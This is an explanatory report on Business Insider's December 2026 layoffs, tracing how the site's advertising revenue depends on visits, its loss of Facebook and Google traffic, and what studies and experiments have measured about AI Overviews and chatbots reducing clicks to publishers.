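# Business Insider's December 2026 staff cuts and the effect of AI answers on its traffic

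## What Business Insider is and how visits become revenue

On 2 December 2026, Business Insider, a news site based in New York, told its employees that it was cutting staff and becoming a smaller company. A spokesperson confirmed that the cut covers about 25% of the workforce (Katz, 2026, *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*). In a memo published in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), chief executive Christian Baesler said the company was making the cuts because search engines and social networks send less reliable traffic and AI answers more and more questions directly.

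How much money, if any, Business Insider loses when its visits fall depends on what it sells and who pays for it.

### The company and its owner

Business Insider writes mainly about business and technology. Barbara Peng, its chief executive until 2026, told staff in a May 2025 memo that the aim was to be essential reading on business, technology and innovation for people set on getting ahead. Roush (2025) published the memo in *Business Insider to cut 21% of staff*. According to Baesler's December memo, Business Insider also covers careers, leadership, the economy, markets and small business, and publishes breaking news, personal essays and first-person stories about life decisions. The company also makes long video documentaries and sends out newsletters.

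For years, part of the site's output was aggregation, short articles that retell what other outlets have reported. Exclusives and other original reporting rose from 40% of the content in 2024 to 80% by August 2026, according to Tobitt's *Non-website audience is focus of revenue growth for new Business Insider CEO*. The shift matters because an AI system can give readers a widely reported fact without sending them to any of the outlets that reported it.

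Henry Blodget, Kevin Ryan and Dwight Merriman launched the site in 2007. It began as Silicon Alley Insider, after a nickname for New York's technology industry, became "Insider" in 2021 to suit broader coverage, and went back to "Business Insider" in 2023, according to Axios' *Business Insider names digital media vet Christian Baesler its permanent CEO* (2026).

The Berlin publisher Axel Springer, owner of the German newspapers Bild and Die Welt, bought control of Business Insider in 2015, paying $343 million for about 88% of the shares. It already held 9%, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's investment company kept the rest. Accounts of the price differ because Axel Springer published two valuations of the whole company, $442 million with cash and debt included and $390 million without. Both were more than double the valuation in January 2015, when Axel Springer acquired its first 9% in an investment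 round (Fortune, 2015). At the time of the sale, Business Insider employed more than 325 people, about half of them journalists. Axel Springer put the most emphasis on Business Insider's audience of 76 million unique visitors a month, which would increase its own worldwide digital audience by two-thirds.

Friede Springer, the founder's widow, and Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive, now control Axel Springer. Together they hold 95% of the shares, the company announced, and a grandson of the founder and a foundation hold the rest. The American investment firm KKR and the Canadian pension investor CPP Investments also held shares until April 2025, when they gave them up and took majority control of the group's job and property advertising businesses, leaving the news business to the family owners. Rusbridger (2026), a former editor of the Guardian, writes in *Mathias Döpfner*, a critical profile,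 that Döpfner makes the decisions in practice.

Axel Springer, which owns Business Insider, had revenue of €2.2 billion in 2025, and its adjusted operating profit rose 29.4% to €241.4 million, according to DPA's *Axel Springer reports higher 2025 profit after split from investors* (2026). Those figures cover the whole group, and Business Insider may have done much worse than the group's other businesses. But a financially healthy owner can choose how long to keep a weak business. In August 2026, Axel Springer told Axios that it had no plans to sell the site at that point.

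### How a visit earns money

Business Insider makes money from advertising, subscriptions, shopping commissions, licensing, events and video. It earns some of this money only when someone opens a page on its site.

Some readers reach Business Insider directly by typing its address, using a bookmark or opening its app. Others follow a link from another service, such as a search engine or a social network. These visits are called referral traffic, and those from unpaid search results are called organic search traffic. Publishers don't pay for organic search traffic, but they don't control it, because the search engine decides which pages to list and in what order. In a staff memo that opens Talking Biz News' *Business Insider’s Peng on how AI and Google have changed web traffic*, Peng compared Google in this role to a "helpful librarian" who ranks material for the user.

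Each time an advertisement loads on a page counts as an impression, and advertisers usually pay per thousand impressions. The publisher sells some of the space directly to brands through its sales staff and much of the rest through automated auctions as the page loads, which is called programmatic advertising. In both cases, a reader who opens three pages is worth roughly three times as much as one who opens a single page. Digiday, a trade publication, described the same dependence at Newsweek, where programmatic income relies on page views and many of those views start with a Google search. Baesler told Tobitt that Business Insider had to stop selling advertising by asking "how much space do we have and what do we sell it for?" He wanted most advertising revenue to come from outside the website within a year, which implies that the website still supplied most of it in August 2026.

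A small number of readers pay for subscriptions. The site uses a dynamic paywall, which blocks articles based on a reader's behaviour rather than after a fixed number of free articles. Business Insider had about 135,000 paying subscribers at the end of 2025, down from about 185,000 three years earlier, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Lost 27% of Paid Subscribers Over 3 Years*, which relied on reporting by the media newsletter Status. By comparison, the site had 30.9 million visits from the United States in June 2026. Subscriptions are commonly a modest source of revenue for publishers, and those who answered a 2026 Digiday survey ranked them sixth among their sources of revenue.

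Publishers also earn commissions when readers buy products they recommend. An article recommending a mattress, for example, links to a retailer, which pays the publisher if the reader follows the link and buys it. People tend to find such articles through a search engine when they are about to buy, which made the business fragile. Peng wrote in May 2025 that the company would close it "given its reliance on search", according to EMARKETER's *Semafor’s success comes from less advertising, more events*. Some of it seems to have survived, since Baesler's December memo makes a new head of growth responsible for commerce.

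Advertising on the site and shopping commissions are the main forms of traffic-sensitive revenue, which rises and falls with the number of visits. Business Insider's other revenue depends much less on visits. Other companies pay to republish its articles, and sponsors pay for a place at an event or for their name on a video series that people watch on YouTube. *Business Insider execs hoping for a reset* (Roush, 2026), citing Status, reports that when Peng reviewed 2025 for her staff, she listed "premium syndication and partnerships" as a business category separate from advertising and subscriptions.

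The whole can be put into one line:

**revenue = visits × revenue per visit + income that does not depend on visits**

Revenue per visit is the traffic-sensitive income divided by the number of visits. For example, an invented site gets 1 million visits a month. Each reader opens two pages, each page shows three advertisements, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand impressions. One visit produces six impressions and earns three cents, so the month's visits earn $30,000. Events and licences add $20,000, for a total of $50,000.

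If half the visits then disappear, advertising falls to $15,000, the other income stays at $20,000, and the total drops to $35,000. Revenue falls by only 30% because 60% of it depended on visits. The larger that share, the more revenue the same loss of traffic removes. Peng put that share at 70% for Business Insider in May 2025, according to Stanciuc's *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (2026).

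A site's costs do not fall when its visits do, because an article takes as long to report for ten thousand readers as for a million. The invented site still has to pay the same salaries, now out of $35,000. It could recover the lost income by doubling its earnings per visit to six cents or by raising its other income from $20,000 to $35,000. Otherwise it has to spend $15,000 less, and most of a newsroom's spending is on people.

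In the short run, subscription income belongs with the part of the formula that does not depend on traffic, because a subscriber who has paid for a year brings in the same sum however often she visits. But many subscribers first came as casual readers. In his interview with Tobitt, Baesler called the website "a great funnel" for subscriptions and newsletters. A site that loses visits today may therefore gain fewer new subscribers and earn less from subscriptions next year.

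### When the answer replaces the visit

An AI answer is text that a search engine or chatbot generates in reply to a question, so the reader may not need to open a source. Google calls its version an AI Overview. It shows these overviews above the ordinary search results and made them available to all users in the United States in May 2024. A zero-click search is one in which the user opens no result. Such searches existed before AI answers, since Google has long displayed information such as the weather or a sports score on its own page. Studies differ on how many additional clicks AI answers take away.

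Each visit the publisher loses this way lowers the first number in the formula by one. Other kinds of business can lose visits with little effect. Catherine Perloff of The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Tafer Hotels & Resorts, a Mexican hotel chain, had lost 25% of its website traffic in a year while its revenue went up. Many other companies that sell no advertising on their sites similarly said that AI chatbots had changed how people search and that their traffic was down, but that their business had not suffered so far.

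A hotel earns money when somebody books a room. If a traveller learns from a chatbot that the hotel has a pool and later books, the hotel has lost a website visit but no money. Most visits to its website earned it nothing, so it can lose many idle ones before bookings fall. A news site funded by advertising earns a little from almost every visitor, including the reader who wants one fact and leaves after twenty seconds. AI answers can most easily satisfy that kind of reader.

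The Information relies on companies' own accounts, and a hotel's revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to search, such as higher room prices. Some of the companies expect to feel the loss later and are already trying new kinds of marketing. The contrast with publishers still holds even if the hotel chain is not typical, because it follows from the arithmetic. Business Insider is somewhere between the two cases. Its subscriptions, events and licences give it some of the hotel's protection, but by Peng's figure they were the smaller part of the business in 2025.

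### How outsiders count visits

Any claim about lost traffic rests on somebody's count, and three kinds of count are in common use.

The publisher has its own traffic data. A small script on every page reports each page view to an analytics program, which groups the pages that one browser opens in a short period into a single visit. The site's servers also log every request they receive. These records are the closest measure of traffic anyone has, but they contain errors. Readers who block scripts or refuse tracking can be missing from the analytics, while automated programs, including those that collect text for AI companies, can inflate the server counts unless someone filters them out. Publishers rarely release these numbers in full, and they choose which ones to release.

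Chartbeat, an analytics company, places a script on its client publishers' pages that counts page views directly and records which service sent each reader. By pooling data from many clients, Chartbeat can show, for example, whether Google is sending less traffic to news sites in general. The pooled data covers only its clients and cannot show what happened at any one of them.

Similarweb collects browsing data from a sample of internet users and from business partners, adds measurements that some site owners share, and uses a statistical model to estimate visits to sites it cannot observe directly. This lets it estimate traffic for a publisher and its rivals by the same method, without needing their permission. But the sample may not resemble a given site's readers, and a change to the model can change a site's figures even if its audience stays the same.

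The three can differ without anyone being dishonest, because they often count different things. A person who comes to a site ten times in a month is one unique visitor and ten visits, and may account for thirty page views. Someone who reads a Business Insider article in another company's news app may add nothing to the website's total. The 76 million monthly unique visitors of 2015 and the 30.9 million American visits of June 2026 can't be used to calculate a rate of decline, because the first figure counts visitors and the second counts visits from a single country.

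Baesler said in August 2026 that Business Insider had more than ten million YouTube subscribers and wrote in December that it had 38 million. The audience is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in four months, so the first number probably covers only the main channel and the second covers all of the company's channels combined.

Comparing two dates in one series, counted by the same method, is safer. Tobitt makes such a comparison, reporting that visits from the United States more than halved in the two years to June 2026, but doesn't say whose count it was.

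## Growth on search and social traffic, and the first cuts, 2007 to early 2025

Business Insider began with three people working on a loading dock in New York. Blodget told Digital Riptide (2013), an interview project on journalism and the internet, that about 2,000 people visited on the first day. The founders had meant to cover New York's technology companies, but half the traffic came from California, and a story about Apple did much better than one about a local start-up. They dropped the local focus, soon added coverage of Wall Street, and published more of what readers liked. By Blodget's figures, the monthly audience grew from about one million after the first year to about 25 million in early 2013.

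### Many stories at low cost

Business Insider got 85% of its revenue from advertising in 2013, according to Institutional Investor's *Henry Blodget Was Banned From the Financial Industry*. Blodget expected automated buying to push down advertising prices across the industry, and he said he had built the company to get by on rates well below average. That works only if each article costs little and many people open it. In 2013 the newsroom had about 50 people, while The Wall Street Journal's had about 1,700. Blodget said the Journal's site was only twice the size of his, which would give Business Insider about 17 times as many readers per journalist. That ratio overstates the difference, because the Journal's staff also produced a daily newspaper.

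Reporters saved time by retelling other outlets' stories, including some behind paywalls, and by compiling lists such as "The Sexiest Men on Wall Street". They wrote headlines for search engines and spread the articles through Google and Facebook. A large screen in the lobby showed the most-viewed stories at that moment.

A critic at the Columbia Journalism Review blamed the site's tone on the economics of the web. When a click earns almost nothing, a publisher needs many of them, and superlatives, capital letters and slideshows attract them. The site ran one headline saying that stocks had tanked when they had not. Blodget answered that chasing only raw views would have filled the site with celebrity gossip, and that popular material has always paid for important work in the media business.

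### Readers from Facebook, then from search

By 2015, social networks were sending publishers more readers than Google. Fortune (2015) reported that the analytics company Parse.ly estimated social networks supplied about 43% of the traffic to its network of more than 400 news and media outlets, and Google 38%. Business Insider belonged to that network, but the estimate is for all the outlets together. Digiday published a breakdown of Business Insider's own visits from social networks, with 67% coming from Facebook, 21% from Reddit and 8% from Twitter.

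That August the company launched a general-interest publication called Insider. It had no website at first, and for nine months its staff made only videos for social networks. According to the company's own account, Business Insider India's *How we built the world's 8th most-watched video publisher in a year* (2016), the staff sorted their 80 most popular videos by topic and chose new subjects from that list, leaving out popular topics, such as war machines and violent crime, that did not appeal to them. Every morning at ten they wrote the number of followers on a whiteboard. By October 2016, Insider's videos were getting 1.6 billion views a month.

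Those views were not website visits, and publishers had almost no way to earn money from them at the time. Julie Hansen, then the company's president, told Digiday that Insider was for "awareness right now and getting to monetization later".

Facebook could also reduce this audience whenever it changed how it ranked posts. *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits* (Ingram, 2016) reported Similarweb estimates that visits from Facebook to Axel Springer's sites fell by 28% in the second quarter of 2016. Some publishers disputed the estimates. The figures covered only desktop computers, so readers moving to their phones may explain part of the drop.

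In January 2018, Facebook began to rank publishers' posts lower in the news feed. Insider halved the number of videos it put on Facebook and made them longer, because Facebook allowed advertisements only in videos of at least three minutes. Its average monthly engagement on Facebook fell by more than 70%, according to Digiday's *‘The plan was never to be Facebook-only’*. Some of that drop came from Insider's decision to publish less. Meanwhile, search had more than doubled its website's audience in the year to February 2018, to 8.4 million monthly visitors, and the company was coming to depend less on Facebook and more on Google.

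For a while this worked very well. In December 2018 Business Insider had more than 98 million monthly visitors in the United States, which by its own account of Comscore's rankings put it second to CNN among general news sites. It made a profit that year on revenue of $100 million. Poynter (2020) reported that in January 2020 Blodget gave his staff three targets for the next five years: a billion monthly visitors, including those on other platforms, a million paying subscribers, and 1,000 journalists and analysts. At the time the company had about 375 million visitors, 200,000 subscribers, and 500 journalists and analysts.

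Blodget also told Poynter that about a third of revenue came from advertising, a third from subscriptions, and the rest from sources such as commerce and licensing. Later that year he told Institutional Investor that advertising supplied half. Both figures are far below the 85% that advertising supplied in 2013, but shopping commissions, like advertising, depend on visits. The subscription income also included a market research business that sold to companies.

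### Facebook retreats and Google changes its rankings

Facebook's importance to publishers declined for years before it collapsed. Press Gazette reported that among 1,350 publishers that Chartbeat measures, Facebook's share of page views from other services fell from 27% in January 2018 to 11% in April 2023. Page views from Facebook fell less sharply, from 2 billion to 1.5 billion, so much of the drop in share came from growth in other sources.

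In May 2023, Facebook changed its algorithm and the decline became much steeper. Publishing executives, speaking anonymously, said Meta, Facebook's owner, had told them that a bug was keeping posts with links from reaching their followers and that traffic would recover within months, but nearly four months later it had not. Business Insider's visits from Facebook in August 2023 were 80% lower than a year earlier, compared with a 62% drop for the 30 or so largest news sites combined, according to Similarweb data in Digiday's *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic*.

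In February 2024, Meta announced that it would close Facebook News, a separate tab for news, in the United States and Australia, and would sign no new commercial deals for traditional news content in those countries. Publishers could still post links, but news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, according to Meta's *An Update on Facebook News* (2024).

The fall in Business Insider's traffic from Facebook is well documented, but its effect on the site's total traffic is not, because the Similarweb data do not give Facebook's share of that total before the fall. Losing 80% of Facebook visits would reduce total traffic by 8% if Facebook had supplied a tenth of it, and by 40% if Facebook had supplied half.

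Google's effect is harder to establish. Google regularly changes how it ranks pages, and a site that drops a few places on many searches can lose many readers without changing anything itself. In *Google search changes result in layoffs at Business Insider*, Keys connects the company's troubles to the 2023 Helpful Content Update, which Google said would favour reliable and authoritative sources, but concedes that Peng named neither Google's changes nor the social networks when she explained the May 2025 cuts. Press Gazette also blames successive Google updates and Facebook, and cites Similarweb estimates that Business Insider's monthly visitors halved from about 160 million in 2020 to about 80 million in the first half of 2025.

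Those estimates combine every source of traffic. Business Insider's search visits fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, Simonetti and Blunt reported in The Wall Street Journal. But neither Keys nor Press Gazette separates the effect of ranking updates from other causes, such as people searching less for the subjects the site covered.

Google's policy on "site reputation abuse" affected a narrower part of publishers' business. A page on a well-known news site tends to rank higher than the same page on an unknown one, because Google's ranking depends partly on the whole site's reputation. Some publishers therefore let outside companies fill a section of their site with discount codes or product reviews. These pages ranked higher than they would have on the outside companies' own sites, and the publishers received a share of the commissions.

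In March 2024, Google announced a ban on outside content placed on a site to exploit its ranking, if the publisher had little involvement in it. The ban took effect in May. On 19 November, Google extended it to all such content, whatever the publisher's involvement, according to its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024). Google also said it had systems that judge a section separately if it is very different from the rest of the site, so a shopping section could lose its advantage without breaking any rule.

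The extension hit publishers just before Black Friday. Tobitt (2024) reported in *Google search change hits publisher Black Friday e-commerce revenue* that Forbes, CNN, Fortune and The Wall Street Journal had lost search rankings for their shopping pages. Google says the policy does not target pages that earn commissions. Barry Adams, a search consultant for news publishers, told Tobitt that Google had also penalised reviews by publishers' own employees, which the policy does not cover. But he said some of the sections had plainly broken the rules and the web was better off without them.

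Tobitt does not list Business Insider among the publishers affected in November. The evidence that it was affected dates from May, when the search consultant Aleyda Solis compared results for popular discount-code searches before and after the policy took effect. Search Engine Journal reported that Business Insider was among the sites that had ranked before and no longer did. Solis did not say that Google had penalised any of them, and discount codes were only one part of Business Insider's shopping business. The evidence that the policy hurt publishers in general is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it hurt Business Insider.

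### The first cuts and the return to the old name

On 20 April 2023, Peng, then the company's president, told staff that it would cut about 10% of the team. In a memo published in *Insider is laying off 10 percent of its US staff* (Roush, 2023), she blamed "economic headwinds that have hurt many of our clients and partners" and did not mention traffic. *Insider to lay off 10% of US-based staff* (Maher, 2023) reported that the company employed about 950 people worldwide, 600 of them in editorial roles, and that a manager in London had told staff there that the international teams would lose nobody. The cut therefore covered at most about 95 jobs, and fewer if the 10% referred only to American staff. The union responded with a 13-day strike.

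In November Blodget became chairman and Peng succeeded him as chief executive. She had joined in 2015 and become president in 2021 (Tobitt, 2023, *Business Insider co-founder Henry Blodget steps aside as CEO*). Peng's first major decision was to restore the name Business Insider, replacing Insider, which had been in use since 2021. According to Talking Biz News' *CEO Peng's note on returning to Business Insider name*, she wanted to put business, technology and innovation back at the centre and make the publication a daily routine for more people.

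Under the new strategy, the company would also put more effort into winning and keeping subscribers than into drawing traffic from social networks. Peng told The Wall Street Journal that the aim was for readers to turn to Business Insider first, in a report quoted by Climateer Investing's *Insider Co-Founder Henry Blodget Steps Down as CEO Amid Strategy Shift* (2023).

Ten weeks later, on 25 January 2024, Peng announced a cut of about 8%. This time she wrote that the company needed to "scale back in some areas" to invest in what its core audience valued most, according to the memo in Roush (2024), *Business Insider laying off 8% of staff*. Again she mentioned neither traffic nor AI. The cut applied worldwide. Spread evenly, it would have taken about 40 of the company's 500 journalists, but it fell unevenly. Many of those who lost their jobs worked on entertainment and lifestyle, an employee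 told Maher (2024), *Business Insider planning to cut 8% of staff worldwide*. The employee complained that the company was dismissing people who had done "the thankless task of getting high traffic numbers", only weeks after Carlson, the editor-in-chief, told London staff that those subjects would be a focus.

The choice of desks fits Peng's explanation, because entertainment stories can bring in many visitors who have no interest in a business publication. It also fits a loss of social traffic, which would have made those stories less profitable.

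Google opened AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024, after both cuts, so visits lost to that general release cannot have caused either one. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so chatbots are harder to rule out, but Peng did not blame them. The company was testing a chatbot in its own work in April 2023, and a spokesperson said "Of course not" when Gizmodo asked whether the cuts were related to it.

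The dates also limit the other explanations for the cuts. The steepest drop in traffic from Facebook began after the April 2023 cut, and the site reputation policy took effect after both cuts. The Facebook losses may have contributed to the January 2024 cut, though Peng did not say so. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) attributed that year's record number of media job cuts partly to a weaker advertising market and partly to less reliable traffic.

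Business Insider was already shrinking before AI Overviews arrived, so AI answers did not cause all of its decline since 2022. They could still have done serious harm later, because a company can cut staff over weak advertising one year and over lost search traffic the next.

### A new editor-in-chief

Carlson announced in May 2024 that he would step down, and in September the company named Jamie Heller as his successor, Reuters reported. Heller had spent more than 20 years at The Wall Street Journal, where she ran global business and technology coverage. She took over that autumn.

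Heller's task was to strengthen the journalism enough to turn readers into paying subscribers, according to the newsletter Status, quoted in *How Heller is remaking Business Insider* (Roush, 2025). By May 2025 the site had doubled its original reporting, Peng wrote in a memo reproduced by PPC Land. Original reporting takes longer than retelling another outlet's story, so each journalist produces fewer articles, and each article has to earn more from advertising or new subscriptions to cover its cost.

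## How AI answers reduce clicks, and what studies have measured since 2024

When Heller took over the newsroom in autumn 2024, Google had been showing AI Overviews to all its US users for several months. How many visits a publisher loses to these AI answers depends on how often they appear on searches that used to lead to its articles, and on how many people still click after reading them.

### From the question to the answer

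Google decides for each search whether to show an AI Overview. It says it shows one when a summary adds something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the quality. It holds back on sensitive, dangerous or rapidly evolving topics, but does not publish the exact rules. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared on 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the others.

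Google then retrieves pages on the subject from its search index, and a version of its language model Gemini uses them to write a summary that links to some of them as sources. Liu (2026) found in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that sites among the top ten ordinary results got a link only 44% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the sites cited were not on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

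Finally, the summary usually appears at the top of the screen. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports that it appeared above every ordinary result in more than 80% of recorded cases. Readers therefore see the answer before any ordinary link, and the first result, which normally gets the most clicks, moves down the page.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

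AI Overviews had spread from the United States to more than 100 countries by early 2025. They now have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*. Estimates of how often they appear vary widely. Liu cites Similarweb figures showing them on 43% of American searches in July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Agarwal and Sen found them on about 42% of their participants' searches in January and February 2026, while the audience research company SparkToro reported a little over 20% for roughly the same months. Xu and colleagues found them on only 13.7%, but they used trending searches, few of which were questions.

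AI Mode, which Google introduced in 2025 and brought to Britain that July, replaces the results page with a conversation in which users can ask follow-up questions. Google says it has more than a billion monthly users. But only 0.34% of American searches went to AI Mode between January and April 2026, according to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). Both can be true, because a person who tries AI Mode once in a month counts as a monthly user. Google also says the number of queries is more than doubling every quarter.

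Chatbots such as ChatGPT affect publishers differently, because the user may never go to Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), a study of browsing records, estimated that wider access to ChatGPT's search function reduced traditional searches by 9.4%, PPC Land reported. A visit to another site accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, each of which can include several questions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. ChatGPT's referrals also went to advertising-funded sites less often than Google's did.

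When people ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, their questions don't appear in Google's figures. Studies of how often people click on Google's results therefore miss the traffic that publishers lose this way.

### Which articles an answer can replace

A short summary can fully answer a question such as what a stock split is, how to ask for a raise or when a company went public. Business Insider covers markets, careers and small business, so some of its articles answer questions like these. A summary can also easily replace articles that retell other outlets' news, since many sites carry the same facts.

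An exclusive is safer at first because no other outlet has the information. But once other outlets have retold it, an AI Overview can give its main facts and link to those outlets instead. Google's policy of limiting AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics gives breaking news some protection, but only while the story is developing. Business Insider's shift to original reporting therefore probably made its output harder, but not impossible, to replace.

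First-person stories may lose fewer clicks to AI answers, because a summary offers little to a reader who wants to know what it was like to leave a job at 50. The best evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site where people write about their own experience. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that AI search increased activity there, and that platforms built on experience gained substantially more than those built on facts. The gain shrank when Google offered a more interactive AI interface, which could answer more of people's questions.

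Reddit is an unusual case, however, because Google has a data agreement with it and AI Overviews cite it more than almost any other site. The researchers also counted comments and commenters rather than visits from search. A personal essay on Business Insider has the same kind of appeal as a Reddit post but may get far fewer citations.

### Clicks with and without an AI Overview

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and published its first results that July. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the work more fully and analyses 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits without an AI Overview and 8% of visits with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session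 after 26% of visits with an overview, compared with 16% of visits without one.

AI Overviews appear more often on long searches and on questions, and people may click less on those anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. After these adjustments, the odds of a click on a one-word search were roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. For a five-word search with a noun and a verb, the odds were about 37% lower. The researchers make no causal claim, and the wording of a search does not fully show what the person wanted. They also collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what participants saw in March.

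Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, compared 150,000 search terms that had an AI Overview with 150,000 informational ones that did not. It calculated how often desktop users clicked on the top result in December 2023 and December 2025. The first group did not yet have AI Overviews in 2023. According to PPC Land, if that group's click rate had changed in the same proportion as the second group's, it would have been 3.7% in December 2025. The actual rate was 1.6%. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) gives the difference as 58%, up from 34.5% in the company's first calculation in April 2025.

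The 58% applies only to the top result on searches with an AI Overview. A publisher could lose much less if its articles usually rank fifth, or if its readers mostly search for things that produce no overview.

SparkToro measured the share of all Google searches in the United States that end without a click. It rose from 60.45% in 2024 to 68.01% in the first four months of 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026*. The remaining 32% includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as Maps and YouTube, so fewer than 32% of searches take someone to an independent website through an unpaid result.

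Three in five searches already ended without a click in 2024. The share has since risen by 7.56 percentage points, but some of that increase may come from a change in method. SparkToro used a browsing panel run by Datos in 2024 and Similarweb data in 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*, SparkToro urges caution in comparing its studies over the years.

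### How a comparison can overstate the effect

Suppose that, before AI answers, 100 searches for a definition led to 20 clicks and 100 searches for a product review led to 50. Google then adds AI Overviews to the definition searches only, and their clicks drop to 15. Comparing searches with and without an overview would show 15 clicks against 50, a gap of 70%. But the overviews reduced clicks by only 25%, from 20 to 15, and the rest of the gap existed before they were added.

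Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse* reports that about 20% of news searches with an AI Overview sent someone to a publisher's site, compared with 30% of those without. Scrunch attributes most of the difference to the kinds of searches on which Google shows overviews. The company works on brands' visibility in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the selection bias it describes is real.

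Comparisons over time have a related problem, because the set of searches without AI Overviews keeps changing. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that the click rate on informational searches without an overview rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. It says the searches that still have no overview tend to come from people who intend to click. The gap between the two groups can therefore widen even if each overview prevents no more clicks than before. This could have inflated Ahrefs' 58% estimate, which uses searches without overviews to predict what would otherwise have happened.

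Changes in which searches show AI Overviews can also make their effect on clicks look smaller. AdExchanger reported data from Semrush, a search software company, showing that the zero-click rate on search terms with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. AdExchanger suggests that people may have become more willing to click. But if Google was adding overviews to searches that had always drawn more clicks, the rate would have fallen without any change in behaviour.

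### What the experiments found

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees AI Overviews. In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 paid participants in the United States and had them install a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. For two weeks, 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure. The remaining 295 participants used AI Mode.

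The first two groups made 70,132 searches. The extension recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview, even if it then removed it, which gives four averages:

| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting advertisements | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| All other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

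AI Overviews reduced clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a 38% drop, and raised the share of searches without such a click from 54% to 72%. On searches that didn't trigger an AI Overview, the extension had nothing to remove and the two groups clicked about equally often, which supports the conclusion that the overviews caused the difference. A June revision of the paper put the drop at 39.8%, PPC Land reported.

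Without the second column, a researcher in this experiment would have compared 0.38 with 0.63 and found a gap of 40%, only slightly larger than the true effect. The bias was small across all searches in the experiment because, when people didn't see the overviews, the searches that produced them led to almost as many clicks as the others. The bias could still be large for news searches, as Scrunch found, and the experiment's results cover all websites together.

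For a publisher, the loss across all searches matters more than the loss on those with an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen found 0.52 clicks per search when overviews were visible and 0.64 when they were hidden, a loss of about 19%. Part of that loss comes from a small difference on searches without overviews, which may be due to chance. Without that difference, the loss is about 16%. A site that depended on searches for questions and definitions would lose more, and one that people mostly looked up by name would lose less.

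The experiment also helps interpret SparkToro's figures. If AI Overviews appear on 42% of searches and raise the zero-click rate on those by 18 percentage points, they raise the overall rate by about 7.6 points, almost exactly the increase SparkToro found between 2024 and 2026. But if they appear on about 20% of searches, as SparkToro estimates, they would explain only about half the increase. AI Overviews are a plausible main cause, but the close match may be a coincidence.

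Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference. But Google chooses where overviews appear, so the searches may also have differed in other ways. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, though that figure is less reliable because many of them dropped out or found ways around AI Mode.

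Paid volunteers on desktop computers may not behave like everyone else, and two weeks is too short to show whether people change their habits. But Liu cites a second randomised experiment from 2026, by Wang and colleagues, and says that in both experiments AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. Two independent experiments with such similar results are stronger evidence than any of the comparisons.

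*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measured the effect on Wikipedia, using the fact that Google launched AI Overviews in the United States long before Germany and France. The study compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 530,000 with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the American launch, visits from search to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French. Other papers cite a loss of about 15% from an earlier version of the study.

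The 5% and 40% figures measure different things. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and in 2024 Google showed overviews on only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, Wikipedia would have lost about 13% of its American visits from search. The estimate assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. It remains statistically significant only if other differences between them after the launch were at most about 40% as large as the biggest change before it, or 35% when French is used for comparison. Faster adoption of chatbots by English speakers, for example, could account for some of the decline.

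Wikipedia carries no advertising and consists largely of facts, so its percentage cannot be applied directly to a business news site. But the study shows the lost clicks in a real site's traffic, even though AI Overviews cite Wikipedia very often.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that AI answers are taking traffic from the web. In August 2025 its head of search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that people were searching more than ever.

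A stable total is compatible with the experiments, because growth in searches can make up for fewer clicks per search. A stable total can also hide large losses at some sites and gains at others. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* pointed out that Google had not said which sites were winning and losing, or how many queries led to a click. Outsiders cannot check the claim without those figures. Google also made the claim when, by Similarweb's estimate, AI Overviews appeared on about a third as many searches as in July 2026.

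Both groups made about the same number of searches over the two weeks, so Agarwal and Sen found no sign that AI Overviews replaced any of the lost clicks by making people search more.

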